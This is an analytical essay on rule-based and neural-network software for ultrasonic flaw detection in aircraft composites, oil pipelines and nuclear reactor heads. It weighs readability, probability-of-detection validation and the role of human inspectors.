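Glued joints make this harder, because both the layer of glue and the back wall return an echo. A thin panel without glue can also produce two echoes, when the sound bounces back and forth inside it. The software distinguishes the two cases with a pair of measurements. If the first echo arrives at time t₁ and the second is the same sound making another round trip, it arrives at t₂ = 2t₁, so

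t₁ − t₂/2 ≈ 0

The first measurement is the ratio of the echo times, t₂/t₁, which is 2 for a repeated bounce and usually different for a glued joint. The second is the change in strength between the echoes. A repeated bounce fades markedly, while the echoes from the glue and the back wall are similar in strength. A straight line on a plot of the two measurements separated most of the examples. Anyone who knows the rule can work out that it is weakest when the glue lies exactly halfway through the panel, because t₂ is then also twice t₁ and only the fading distinguishes the two cases.

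Once it has a map of the back wall, the software applies five criteria, each with its own code:

| Code | What triggers a call |
|---|---|
| TOF+ | An echo from inside the panel exceeds a threshold, which adapts to the panel's noise |
| BW- | The back-wall echo falls by a set amount |
| BWp | The back-wall echo is weak enough to suggest porosity over a large enough share of an area |
| TOF2 | An echo arrives too early to have come from the back wall |
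| BW2 | The back-wall echo weakens beneath a glued joint |

In the published test, the limit for BW- was a fall of 13 decibels, to about 22% of the reference amplitude. The criteria overlap by design. In one scan, a triangular insert between the probe and the glue may not have weakened the back-wall echo quite enough to trigger BW2, but TOF2 detected it.

Finally, the software groups neighbouring pixels and discards groups that are too small. Each pixel is about 2 mm wide, and the original minimums were an area of 8 pixels and a width of 3 pixels in each direction. The smallest flaw that the software has to find is a quarter of an inch square, which covers about 3 × 3 pixels. If two of those nine pixels are too weak to register, the software discards a flaw that it should have reported.

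### What the inspector sees

The screen shows a table of numbered calls beside a C-scan marked with the same numbers. Each row gives the code for the criterion that triggered the call, the length, width and area of the indication, and its signal level relative to the limit. Three further values show whether the indication lies near an edge, at a change in thickness or over a glued joint, and turn yellow if it does. The inspector can open the underlying signals and a short description of each call. An expert can change the limits for a new type of part.

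Suppose a row contains a BW- call with the thickness value in yellow. The back-wall echo often weakens where a panel changes thickness, so the inspector has a specific reason to doubt the call and knows which signal to examine. The neural score of 0.31 for the weld crack gave no such guidance.

AFRL calls its general approach "intelligence augmentation". The software combines inspectors' rules, physical simulation and statistical learning, or any two of them, and a person stays in charge. Lindgren has the inspector check that the data are good enough to use and make the final decision on each indication.

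However, the inspector does not necessarily read everything. Lindgren describes software that screens out data without signs of a defect so that inspectors can concentrate on the rest. The table of reasons has no row for flaws that the software misses, but the C-scan beside it may help inspectors find them. In one test panel, the software missed a piece of sticky note embedded between the plies, although it was faintly visible on the map of arrival times. An inspector who looked over the whole map could notice it.

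### Forty scans and a changing answer key

Welter and colleagues tested the software on 40 scan files with more than 400 known flaws, mostly artificial inserts and patches of porosity. They compared successive versions:

| | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 337 of 386 | 370 of 402 |
| Larger than ¼ inch square | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| ¼ inch square | 82.4% | 90.9% |
| Smaller than ¼ inch square | 27.8% | 44.4% |
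| False calls | 263 | 119 |
| Area scanned per false call | 301 cm² | 665 cm² |

They conclude that detection appears to meet the target for quarter-inch inserts. The percentages imply that the final version found 130 of 143 flaws of that size. If these were independent trials, the 95% lower confidence bound on the POD would be about 86%, which falls short of the 90/95 criterion. Detection of larger flaws would meet the criterion comfortably.

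Even 86% is probably too high, because the team revised the software using the same 40 files. The team also revised the answer key after experts recognised some of the false calls as genuine porosity and wrinkles that the key had omitted. False calls fell from 191 to 100 between two rounds that list the same software version and the same limits, so much of the total improvement may have come from the new key. The software deserves some credit for finding the unlisted flaws, but the change of key makes the before-and-after comparison a poor measure of how much the rules improved.

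The reason codes were useful to the developers. The back-wall criterion produced about 60% of the false calls, but only 8% of the real flaws were caught by that criterion alone. The team traced many of these false calls to tape on the panel edges, water on the back surface and the angle of the probe on curved parts, and reports that such calls are extremely rare in production data. Another group of false calls, at the edges of glued joints where the thickness changes, also occurs in production, and the team knows which rule to adapt.

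Readable limits also make trade-offs easy to measure. When the team reduced the minimum width from 3 pixels to 2, the software found three more flaws and made 26 more false calls. The screen uses yellow to show the inspector which indications failed the original limit.

The final version still missed four large flaws. Two were triangles of sticky note, which tends to soak up resin during manufacture and then reflects little sound. One was a weak plastic insert that a different back-wall limit would have caught, and the last was an insert that the scan only partly covered. These would be good entries in a list of explicit failure modes. The partial scan would be especially useful to list, since the inspector could rescan the edge.

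At one false call per 665 cm², a wing skin of 20 square metres would produce about 300. The rate on real parts may be much lower, because the test panels had tape and water on them, but someone would still have to dismiss the false calls that remain. Welter and colleagues say that detection, false calls and the time inspectors need for this review should all be measured before certification, but they report only the first two. Lindgren later wrote that the software had greatly accelerated inspection, but that exact figures were not available for publication. The team also did not compare inspectors who could see the software's reasons with inspectors who could not.

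### Trained models and levels of automation

Tunukovic tested a design with three trained models in place of the written rules. Like the reactor-video software, the work comes from the University of Strathclyde. The aircraft manufacturer Spirit AeroSystems supported it financially and made the two test panels. These contained 36 artificial inserts, with 24 in a plate of stepped thickness (panel A) and 12 in a skin with stiffeners attached (panel B).

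The first model, an autoencoder, reads B-scans. It learns to compress and rebuild scans of sound material, so it rebuilds a scan with a defect badly. The software measures the mean squared error between the scan and the rebuilt version, and flags the scan if

error > 1.5 × median error

This assumes that most of the scans are sound. The second model, an object detector trained on simulated defects, draws boxes around suspicious areas of the C-scan. The third works through the full three-dimensional data. It predicts a range for each value from the ones before it and flags values outside that range.

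Tunukovic arranges these models into levels of automation. Level 0 is manual analysis. At Level 1, the inspector reads all the data and all the AI's suggestions. At Level 2, the system automatically accepts areas where the first two models agree and sends only their disagreements to the inspector. At Level 3, the third model settles the disagreements and the inspector supervises. The team did not test Level 4, which would be a single model with no inspector.

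| System | Defects found, of 36 | False calls | Computing time, panels A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 33 | 7 | 2.3 s, 2.3 s |
| Object detector | 36 | 4 | 0.2 s, 0.6 s |
| Three-dimensional model | 36 | 9 | 221 s, 380 s |
| Level 2 | 33, and 3 left to the inspector | 11 left to the inspector | 2.4 s, 2.9 s |
| Level 3 | 36 | 0 | 94 s, 57 s |

The object detector found every defect on its own in under a second, so the other two models contributed to the Level 3 result only by removing its four false calls. Finding 36 out of 36 would put the lower bound on the POD at 92% if the inserts were alike and the trials independent. But the inserts varied in size and depth and came from only two panels, so the figure doesn't apply to any particular kind of flaw. The study also included no natural defects, such as porosity. This omission matters because the method removes the back-wall echo,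 which inspectors rely on to recognise porosity.

No inspectors took part either. The Level 2 figures assume that a person would judge all 14 disputed areas correctly, and the times cover only the computing. For comparison, Tunukovic cites typical inspection times for a larger part, because the team had not timed anyone on these panels. The time saved is probably still large, but the study doesn't measure it.

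Level 1 is the only AI-assisted level where the inspector routinely checks what the AI has ignored as well as what it has flagged. At Level 2, the inspector focuses on the disagreements between the two models. The inspector is free to audit the rest, but nothing prompts them to check an area that both models have passed over. At Level 3, a person no longer needs to review the disagreements. If only one of the three models detected a defect, the system would reject it as a false call.

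The case for Levels 2 and 3 depends on the models making different mistakes. They were trained on different data and use different views, which should help. But the first two models use the same procedure to remove the back-wall echo, so if it also removes a defect, both may miss it. Both also have trouble detecting defects about 3 mm across. The smallest insert in the panels was 5 mm square, so the test could not show whether they miss the same small defects. Spirit's limits allow some delaminations several times that area, depending on where they are, so the weakness may not matter for this job, but an inspector at Level 2 should still know about it.

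The inspector can mainly check the answer at each of these levels. The object detector outputs a bounding box and a confidence score, and Tunukovic calls it a black box. The autoencoder flags a suspicious cross-section but does not locate the defect within it. The three-dimensional model produces a detailed map of anomalies. An inspector can usefully compare all of these outputs with the raw signals, but none includes a reason as specific as a BW- code and a signal level.

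Tunukovic argues that older rule-based tools perform poorly on noisy or complex signals and need frequent manual adjustment. Welter and colleagues' repeated revisions lend some support to the claim about adjustment. But the two sets of results cannot show which approach detects more flaws, because the rule-based software was tested on far more of them, including the resin-soaked paper it failed on.

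A third study, *Learning defects from aircraft NDT data*, falls between the two designs. Its classifier for fibre-metal laminates uses hand-chosen image measurements, mainly edge directions, and separates defects from sound areas with a linear boundary. It outperformed a decision tree, a type of model often considered readable, but the tree used different image measurements, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of readability.

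### What counts as evidence for an aircraft

Lindgren (2023), in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, argues that software for finding flaws in aircraft must have a measured capability with statistical bounds, because engineers use the inspection's detection performance to calculate the risk that the structure will fail, as in NASA's lifetime calculations. They therefore need to know how wrong the performance figure could be, as well as whether the average is good.

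Lindgren illustrates the danger with an experiment on synthetic data. Researchers trained a neural network on between 50 and 14,000 data points with varying amounts of noise. More data and less noise reduced the average error, but with small training sets, some results were far from the average even without noise. Lindgren compares these outliers to large flaws that an inspection misses. This is only an analogy, since the experiment measured numerical error and contained no flaws. But small training sets are normal in aviation, because air forces tend to repair or replace a troublesome part before many examples of its cracks accumulate.

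Simulated flaws could fill the gap if they captured the variation in real ones. Lindgren thinks proving that they do would take about as much real data as the simulation was supposed to replace. Even a simple bolted joint between two metal sheets can involve up to 22 variables.

A POD study needs at least 40 flaws if it analyses signal strength and 60 if it counts hits and misses. The flaws must be independent of each other, and developers must not test the software on the data they used to train it. Neither composite study meets this standard. Welter and colleagues had enough flaws but kept adjusting the software to them, while Tunukovic had only 36.

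Lindgren's requirements do not include readability. Written rules avoid the need for a huge training set and make it easier to find out why a test went badly. But a rule-based tool still has to pass the same POD study as a neural network, and a readable explanation cannot make up for a poor result. I think this is right, because the clarity of a rule is not an input to the risk calculation.

The Air Force's experience fits this view. In 2004 it deployed software to find fatigue cracks in a wing beam of the C-130 transport, where echoes from fastener holes can look like cracks. The software combined rules and simulations with a neural network, so it was not a pure glass-box model. The developers refined it on more than 2,000 inspection opportunities, using salvaged parts and mock-ups, and it underwent a full POD study before deployment. Field teams then collected the data, and an engineer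 made the final decision on each suspected crack.

The original screen showed little more than a red or green light. People wanted to know why the software had made a call, so the developers added more specific feedback, including a warning when a signal was too weak or incomplete to judge. They also trained inspectors to recognise the B-scan pattern produced by certain combinations of structure and fastener, which were known to cause occasional false calls. These additions gave inspectors part of the basis for the software's decisions and made some of its failure modes explicit. Comparing inspectors' results on the old and new screens would have tested the value of the additions directly, but Lindgren reports only the validation of the inspection as a whole.

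## Sizing defects from readable measurements instead of whole images

None of the teams described so far ran a readable model and an opaque one on the same flaws, so their results cannot show how much accuracy the readable one loses. Pyle et al. (2023), in *Interpretable and explainable machine learning*, come closer to this comparison by sizing the same cracks from whole ultrasonic images and from a few readable measurements. They assumed that an earlier step had already found the cracks, so they did not test detection.

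The application is oil pipeline inspection, in which a cylindrical tool called a pig travels with the oil at about 2 metres per second, takes ultrasonic readings every 2 mm and stores the data on suspected cracks for later analysis. Pyle (2023), in *Application of machine learning to ultrasonic nondestructive evaluation*, illustrates the stakes with the 2020 Colonial pipeline spill. A crack in the pipe wall released at least 1.4 million gallons of oil, and the clean-up has cost more than $55 million.

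### Crack depth and the 6 dB drop

The decision to repair depends mainly on how far the crack goes through the wall, because that largely determines how long the pipe will last. If a crack has length L and leans at an angle θ from the perpendicular, its depth is

D = L cos θ

A 4 mm crack that leans by 20 degrees is about 3.8 mm deep. Engineers who overestimate the depth may dig up a pipe that could have stayed in service, while underestimating it may lead them to leave a crack that will leak.

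The traditional way to size a crack from an ultrasonic image is the 6 dB drop. The software finds the brightest pixel, keeps the connected pixels that are at least half as strong (a fall of 6 decibels halves the amplitude), and draws the smallest rectangle that encloses them. The longest side is the estimated length. The threshold is half because when the probe sits half on and half off the end of a large flat crack, about half of the echo comes back.

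This works quite well for upright cracks. In Pyle's examples, the method sizes an upright 4 mm crack at 3.5 mm, but it sizes a 4 mm crack tilted by 20 degrees at only 1.9 mm. The echoes from the tilted crack's face and tip are too weak to be included, so the box encloses only the bright echo from the corner where the crack meets the surface. In Pyle's first set of tests, the method undersized cracks by 0.86 mm on average, which is more dangerous than oversizing them.

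### Seven numbers for each image

Pyle et al. replace the box with a smooth, oval hill called an elliptical Gaussian. If x runs along the pipe wall and z runs through its thickness, the height of the hill at any point is

f(x, z) = A exp(−u²/2σX² − v²/2σZ²) + B

where

u = (x − x₀) cos Θ + (z − z₀) sin Θ

v = (z − z₀) cos Θ − (x − x₀) sin Θ

Here u and v are distances from the centre of the hill along its two axes. The software adjusts seven parameters to minimise the sum of the squared differences between f and the brightness of the image. Each parameter describes something an inspector would recognise:

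| Parameter | Physical meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Strength of the echo above the background |
| x₀ | Position along the wall |
| z₀ | Position within the wall's thickness |
| σX | Spread of the echo along the wall |
| σZ | Spread of the echo through the wall |
| Θ | Tilt of the echo |
| B | Background noise level |

One of these, σZ, is closely related to the 6 dB drop. If the background is zero, the Gaussian falls to half its peak height at a distance of σZ√(2 ln 2) from the centre, so its 6 dB length is about 2.36σZ. The Gaussian therefore provides the traditional measurement along with the strength and background level, and it has no sharp cut-off that a slightly weaker pixel could miss.

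Each crack has four images, two from the sensor array on each side of it. One of the two comes from sound that returns as a shear wave, which shakes the metal sideways, and the other from sound that returns as a longitudinal wave, which compresses it. The team crops each image to 10 × 20 pixels around the crack, and the fitting step reduces the resulting 800 pixels to 28 numbers. A neural network then estimates the crack's depth from those numbers alone.

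### The cost in millimetres

The team trained its networks on 14,343 sets of simulated images and tested them on 1,269 sets of real images of narrow slots cut into a 10 mm stainless-steel plate. The main comparison was with a convolutional network, which learns its own patterns from the images. The team also tried principal components, which summarise each image as a blend of a few standard patterns. These patterns capture most of the variation between images but have no physical meaning.

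| What the sizing used | Typical error (mm) |
|---|---|
| Cropped images, convolutional network | 0.58 |
| Gaussian parameters, neural network | 0.71 |
| Principal components, neural network | 0.73 |
| 6 dB boxes and echo strength, neural network | 0.84 |
| 6 dB boxes alone, average longest side | 1.26 |

The errors are root mean squares, which give large mistakes extra weight. The error with readable inputs is 0.13 mm, or about 23%, higher than with whole images, but almost 50% lower than with the traditional method.

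Whether 0.13 mm matters depends on the repair rule. Suppose that engineers must repair cracks 4 mm deep and will accept a 5% chance of leaving one of exactly that depth. If the errors are normally distributed and average zero, they have to repair every crack with an estimated depth above

4 − 1.645 × error

That is 3.05 mm with the convolutional network and 2.83 mm with the Gaussian parameters. Using the readable parameters would mean extra repairs to cracks with estimates between those two values. On a pipeline with few such cracks, the extra repairs could be worthwhile if the readable inputs help engineers catch mistakes.

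The errors may be larger on real pipelines, where cracks have more complex shapes and textures than machined slots. The 1,269 image sets are also far from independent, because the team imaged fewer than 30 slots from many positions. Pyle also dropped the slots that leaned by 12 degrees, because they produced extra echoes that affected the sizing and weren't in the simulation. He considers this effect specific to the data set. I would still list it as an explicit failure mode, because it shows how the networks can go wrong when real echoes differ from simulated ones.

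### Shapley values

Readable inputs don't by themselves show how the network used them, so Pyle et al. calculate Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the measurements, and the result is the difference between the estimate for one crack and the average estimate.

Suppose that a network uses only the echo strength A and the spread σZ. To leave out a measurement, the software substitutes values from other cracks and averages the resulting estimates. The numbers below are invented:

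| Measurements included | Estimated depth (mm) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.5 |
| A only | 2.7 |
| σZ only | 3.3 |
| Both | 3.9 |

Adding A first raises the estimate by 0.2 mm, and adding σZ then raises it by another 1.2 mm. In the reverse order, σZ adds 0.8 mm and A adds 0.6 mm. The Shapley value is each measurement's average contribution over the two orders, which is 0.4 mm for A and 1.0 mm for σZ. Together they account for the full 1.4 mm above the average estimate.

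The 28 measurements can be included or left out in about 268 million combinations. The team therefore used a sampling method called kernel SHAP, with 750 combinations and 450 substitute examples for each crack.

The results mostly agree with the physics. The echo strength in the two longitudinal views and σZ in the two shear views had much more influence than the other measurements. Stronger and longer echoes raised the estimated depth. The network also raised its estimates for cracks close to the array, where the sound doesn't cover the whole crack, and for cracks that lean towards the array and return a weak longitudinal echo. The background level and the spread along the wall, which traditional sizing ignores, had little influence.

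σX had an unusually large effect in three test cases. The crack had returned almost no echo in one of the longitudinal views, so the software had fitted a wide hill mostly to noise. Pyle et al. suspect that the network uses a wide hill as a sign that a view contains no useful signal, and they recommend sending such cases for further analysis. This explicit failure mode is useful because an inspector could see that a hill had been fitted to noise without knowing anything about neural networks. These cases also contradict the team's claim that sizing from these measurements is guaranteed to depend on the crack's echo.

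### What stays opaque

The network that estimates defect size from the measurements is still a black box. It has 76% fewer weights than the convolutional network, but nobody could work through its calculation by hand, and the Shapley values are an after-the-fact explanation.

In the two-measurement example, including both measurements adds 0.4 mm more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley values hide this interaction by splitting the extra amount equally between the two. A different network in which A always adds 0.4 mm and σZ always adds 1.0 mm would have the same Shapley values for this crack. If an engineer discovered that A was wrong and removed it, the estimate would fall to 3.3 mm in the first network and 3.5 mm in the second, but the engineer could not tell from the Shapley values which to expect.

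The method also treats the measurements as independent, although a deeper crack tends to have both a stronger and a longer echo. Mixing values from different cracks can produce combinations that no real crack would produce, and the explanation then depends partly on how the network responds to those combinations. Pyle et al. acknowledge that the independence assumption prevents Shapley values from fully explaining the model.

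The researchers nevertheless expect the values to help operators trust estimates and notice when the network isn't working properly. They prefer these values to heatmaps because an inspector can usually already see where the echo is. But no inspectors took part in the study, and the researchers don't report whether the three unusual cases had larger sizing errors than the others. That comparison would have been a simple first test of whether odd explanations tend to accompany wrong answers.

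### Does accuracy require opacity?

Engineers disagree about whether the 23% is a special case or an example of a general rule. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), an Idaho National Laboratory report, describes an inherent trade-off in which the most accurate methods are the least explainable, and vice versa.

Their own experiment gives a more mixed answer. They used records from cooling-water pumps at the Salem nuclear plant to detect fouling, in which grass and debris from the river block the flow. They trained six types of model and measured recall, the share of fouling records that each one caught. The table gives the median over many settings of each model:

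| Model | Equal numbers of healthy and fouled records | Five healthy records per fouled one |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Boosted trees | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Simple Bayesian model | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Linear classifier | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Decision tree | 0.98 | 0.00 |

With equal numbers of healthy and fouled records, the decision tree, which a person can read as a series of questions, did as well as the neural network. A larger neural network didn't do noticeably better on unfamiliar pumps. With five healthy records for each fouled one, the typical tree classified everything as healthy. Walker and colleagues conclude that complex models can do better when the data are unbalanced or poorly prepared, but otherwise perform similarly to readable ones. This conclusion is much weaker than the trade-off in their summary.

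The tree's collapse may also be partly due to its settings. The trees could not split a group of records that held less than a set share of the data, and that share ranged from 10% to 50%. Fouled records made up only about 17% of the unbalanced data, so many of the trees were probably too coarse to isolate them. Recall alone does not account for false calls, so a model that flagged every record would have scored 1.00. Imbalance is still a serious concern for inspection, where flaws are rare.

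The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful measurements. One of her examples is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use and that has more than 130 inputs.

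She also argues that comparing models on a fixed data set misses the main benefit of readability, which is that people who understand a model can find faults in the data, fix them and train it again. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements.

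Rudin also objects to after-the-fact explanations of black-box models. She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, so any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. Pyle et al. adopt her definitions and agree that "summaries of predictions" would be a more accurate name for such explanations.

The crack-sizing results partly support both sides. The convolutional network was the most accurate method and the least readable, as Idaho's rule predicts. The team also needed a fairly large network to get good results from the readable measurements. On the slots used to choose the design, the error fell from 0.61 mm with about 4,500 weights to 0.39 mm with about 600,000, and larger networks did no better. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in accuracy for images, so the convolutional network's modest advantage here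 doesn't refute her.

In her favour, the Gaussian parameters were at least as accurate as the principal components, which are much harder to interpret. Data preparation also mattered more than the choice between readable and raw inputs. Cropping the images to remove stray echoes cut the convolutional network's error by 29%, which implies an error of about 0.82 mm without cropping. The readable inputs, at 0.71 mm, were therefore more accurate than the black box without cropping. An engineer had to understand the images to crop them this way, but did not need a readable model.

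The study doesn't clearly favor either side, because it didn't include a fully readable model. A short formula or a small decision tree using the same 28 numbers would have tested Rudin's claim directly. The team has published its code and data, so another group could run this comparison with little effort. Rudin suggests that companies selling black boxes for high-stakes decisions should at least have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, and I think this would be sensible for inspection software too.

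### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has not settled the dispute. *Machine-Learning-Based Diagnostic Framework for Passive Ultrasonic Detection of Railway Wheel Defects* (2026) uses readable measurements of sound, mainly how quickly it dies away, to identify types of wheel defect. The classifier combines many decision trees and has a balanced accuracy of 0.66, so on average it correctly identifies about two-thirds of each type. This is far too low for unsupervised use, but the recordings themselves may not separate the defects well, so the readable measurements may not be the cause. The researchers plan to add more complex measurements and more powerful models, which would probably make the system harder to read.

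In *Multi-defect reconstruction in nondestructive testing*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead use a neural network to map several defects at once from guided waves, which are ultrasonic waves that travel along a structure. They then interpret what happens inside the network, which they say can reinforce confidence in the model, but only a trial with inspectors could show whether that confidence was deserved.

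Other researchers make the model's uncertainty visible instead of its reasoning. Pyle's thesis does this for crack sizing by training several networks and measuring how much their estimates differ. Outside ultrasound, *GenVoid* (2026) reconstructs hidden holes from how a part's surface moves under load, and maps the probability that each point lies in a hole. For a part with two holes, the overlap between the reconstructed and real holes (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.988 with clean data to 0.841 with 1% noise and 0.371 with 10%. The most probable regions stayed on the real holes, but low probabilities spread around them. An engineer could see from this spread that the edges were unreliable and rely less on the estimated size.

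*Interpretable Computer Vision for Defect Detection in X-ray Tomography* (2026) combines the two approaches for ceramic composites used in aircraft. Its network classifies small image patches by comparing them with learned typical examples, called prototypes. Most of its errors fall into a few "uncertainty islands", groups of patches that the network represents similarly. If the same islands appeared in new parts, developers could describe them to inspectors as explicit failure modes. The study used only four specimens, so the islands could easily differ in production.

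## A neural network accepted on test results: reactor-vessel heads

In 2025, inspectors at Ringhals, a nuclear plant in Sweden, began using a neural network that gives no reasons for its output. It screens ultrasonic recordings from the lid of the reactor vessel and marks the parts a person should look at. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research with power companies, developed the system with the Finnish company Trueflaw. The Swedish qualification body approved the network after it found every flaw in a test. This makes it a useful black-box comparison for the readable systems.

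### A quarter of an inch in four miles

A pressurised-water reactor has a thick steel lid with 60 to 80 small openings called head penetrations. A long metal tube through each opening lets operators control the nuclear reaction. Cracks can grow in the hot, pressurised metal, and a crack that goes all the way through lets reactor water out.

When the plant shuts down for maintenance (an outage), technicians move an ultrasonic probe over the inside of each tube. They commonly use time-of-flight diffraction, which needs one transducer to send sound and another, a fixed distance 2s away, to receive it. Some of the sound takes the shortest route, just under the surface, and arrives first as the "lateral wave". Some bounces off the far side of the tube wall and arrives last. If there is a crack in between, its tip scatters sound in all directions, and a little of it reaches the receiver. For a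 tip at depth d, midway between the transducers, the sound travels 2√(s² + d²). With sound speed c and arrival time t, the depth is therefore

d = √((ct/2)² − s²)

Suppose the transducers are 20 mm apart and sound travels at 5.9 mm per microsecond. The lateral wave arrives after 3.4 microseconds, and the signal from a crack tip 6 mm deep arrives after 4.0. The sound travels further when the tip is not midway between the transducers, so the tip appears as an arc in the image as the probe moves past. Analysts look for this arc and for a break in the lateral wave, which a crack causes if it opens on the inner surface.

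EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) estimates that the recordings from one head are equivalent to about four miles of data. A sign of trouble may take up only one or two lines, about a quarter of an inch, or roughly a millionth of the total. Analysts work in shifts around the clock to click through the data.

Analysts sometimes miss flaws. In *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Sanquist and Harrison (2021) examine two cases in which flaws in reactor heads were clearly visible once people went back to the recordings. At the Shearon Harris plant in 2012, analysts who had worked long hours in a cramped, noisy space missed a 0.26-inch (6.6 mm) indication. At Palisades, a crack grew for 12 years before inspectors found a leak in 2018. The analysts there mistook the signal for a harmless feature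 of the tube's shape because they believed that cracks could not start on the inner surface. They also compared each scan only with the most recent one, which hid the growth. Nobody independently reviewed the data in either case.

Software that highlights suspicious parts of the data could plausibly have helped at Shearon Harris, where the problem was probably tiredness and distraction. It would less obviously have helped at Palisades, where the analysts had explained the signal wrongly and might have dismissed it again even if it was highlighted. Sanquist and Harrison found no research on how people analyse this kind of data, so they turned to radiology for a comparison. In one classification of radiologists' errors, 42% were findings that the reader hadn't seen. Many of the others came from faulty reasoning, overreliance on an earlier report or stopping the search after the first finding.

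### What the network marks

*AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections* (EPRI, 2022) reports that the developers trained the network on recordings from retired vessels, from new vessels before they entered service, and from mock-ups with known flaws. These recordings did not contain enough data, so the developers added virtual flaws, which are recorded or simulated flaw signals inserted into other inspection data. This way, one crack can appear at many positions and against many backgrounds. The network learned to recognise both the arcs and the breaks in the lateral wave.

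All the flaws in the available recordings ran along the length of the tube, so the network was trained on cracks that run around the tube only through virtual flaws. Lindgren's doubts about simulated flaws in aircraft apply here too, since a network can only learn the variation that its developers include. This reliance on virtual flaws would be sensible to include in a list of explicit failure modes, although the network did flag flaws running around the tube in later tests.

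An inspector copies the recording to a small computer on site. In less than a minute, the computer produces a report that opens in an ordinary web browser, with the suspicious stretches highlighted. A qualified inspector reviews each one and decides what it is.

The network highlights a stretch of tube for the inspector to check, but it doesn't show which feature triggered the highlight or why. By contrast, a BW- code in AFRL's composite software means that the back-wall echo was too weak. EPRI would prefer to draw a box around each indication, as it does in a related system for welds, but that requires more complex models and more detailed labels on the training data. The box would show where the indication is, but it still wouldn't explain why the network flagged it.

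After qualification, the developers freeze the network's weights, so the same recording always produces the same output. If the network kept learning, the version in the plant would soon differ from the version that passed the test. Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio of EPRI told EPRI Journal that this would make qualification impossible.

### Old recordings, a new head and mock-ups

EPRI reports three tests besides the field trial. The most interesting one used recordings from a US plant where analysts had overlooked or misread cracks on the inner surface in several successive inspections. That sounds very much like Palisades, though EPRI doesn't name the plant. The table includes the field trial for comparison:

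| Test | Share of data flagged | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings with flaws that analysts had missed or misread | 13% | Every flawed region flagged |
| 65 penetrations in a new head | Under 1% of the sound data | Not tested |
| Field trial | 5%, then 2% after retraining | Same result as the usual inspection |
| Mock qualification | 13% to 59% | Every flawed region flagged |

In the first test, the network highlighted every flaw that earlier analysts had got wrong. Nobody tested whether analysts who saw the highlights would have judged those flaws correctly. Giving the same recordings to new analysts, some with the highlights and some without, could have helped answer this.

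The network flagged more of these recordings than it did in the field trial because most came from an inspection setup that was rare in its training data. The unfamiliar setup doesn't seem to have made it miss anything. Flagging too much is a better way to fail than missing something, but one plant isn't enough to show that the network always fails this way.

The mock qualification tested the network on more than five times the data that a US procedure qualification requires. The flaws varied in size and direction and included fine networks of surface cracks. EPRI reasonably attributes the high flag rates to the density of flaws in the specimens. But finding every flaw is less impressive when the network flags up to 59% of the data. A flagged stretch also counts as a success if it contains a flaw, whatever feature caused the network to flag it. In a crowded specimen, the network could flag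 a stretch because of one crack and be credited with finding a second that it hadn't detected. EPRI gives neither the number of flaws nor a breakdown of results by size, so there is no POD curve.

### Seventy-eight penetrations at an American plant

EPRI and Trueflaw tried the system at a US plant in early 2022, alongside the normal inspection. The plant's inspection company analysed all the data. A separate team used the network, and the two groups communicated only through the plant's own staff.

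The team began with recordings from the plant's previous outage. The network flagged about 5% of the data, including places with known indications from earlier repairs. The team finished the analysis in four hours, and an analyst estimated from experience that it would have taken nearly three days without the network.

A known, harmless condition at the ends of the tubes caused many of the flags. The team retrained the network on site with three files from the old recordings, then checked it against benchmark data to make sure it still detected flaws. The flag rate fell to 2%.

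The team then used the retrained network on the new recordings:

- It flagged about 2% of the data from 78 penetrations.
- This reduced the data to review from 4.4 miles (7 km) to 463 feet (141 m).
- The analysis took about 4 minutes per penetration, or a little over 5 hours in total.
- The team reached the same result as the inspection company.

The network probably saved a lot of time, although nobody timed the same analysts without it. The published comparison figures don't clearly agree. EPRI Journal cites an estimate of 90 minutes to review a single penetration, but Sanquist and Harrison give that figure for the data from an entire weld. At 90 minutes each, 78 penetrations would take 117 hours, which is hard to reconcile with the field team's "nearly three days".

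The agreement with the inspection company is weaker evidence, because both groups could have missed the same crack. EPRI also doesn't report how many relevant indications there were, or whether any were new cracks. If all of them were old repairs, the trial mainly showed that the network doesn't flag too much.

### Learning an opaque model's habits

During the trial, the analysts recorded what triggered each flag. About 56% of the flags came from the boundary with the weld or from mechanical marks on the tube. EPRI considers these flags appropriate because an inspector has to look at such signals to rule out a crack. Only about 13% came from noise, with no identifiable cause in the tube.

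People could therefore find a cause for about 87% of the flags from the data alone, and the 4 minutes per penetration included the time spent recording it. A reason code saves very little time if the analyst can see within seconds that a signal comes from a weld. It might still have helped at Palisades, where the analysts' own explanation was the problem.

People can also discover an opaque model's failure modes without examining its internals. The team ran the network, logged the cause of each flag and noticed that one cause kept recurring. An engineer could have predicted some errors of the readable rules for the reactor videos before running them. With the network, the team had to wait for errors to happen, but it still learned something specific about the ends of the tubes.

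The team's next step is more doubtful. It taught the network not to flag harmless signals at the tube ends, when it could have left the network alone and told analysts to expect those flags. The change saves work at every later inspection, but it could also make the network less sensitive to a real crack in the same place. The benchmark check would reveal this only if the benchmark contained cracks near tube ends, and EPRI doesn't say whether it did. Adelard points out that retraining can change a network's behaviour on any input.

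People can also learn only about false calls from a log of flags, because the log has no entry for a crack the network overlooks. To learn about misses, the team would have needed known flaws in the data or a full second reading, and would have had to record the causes of any misses in the same way.

### Ringhals

Vattenfall, the Swedish utility that runs Ringhals, wanted shorter outages and decided to have the network screen all the data before any analyst saw it. EPRI's Leif Esp told EPRI Journal that his team had thought this "kind of an aggressive first step".

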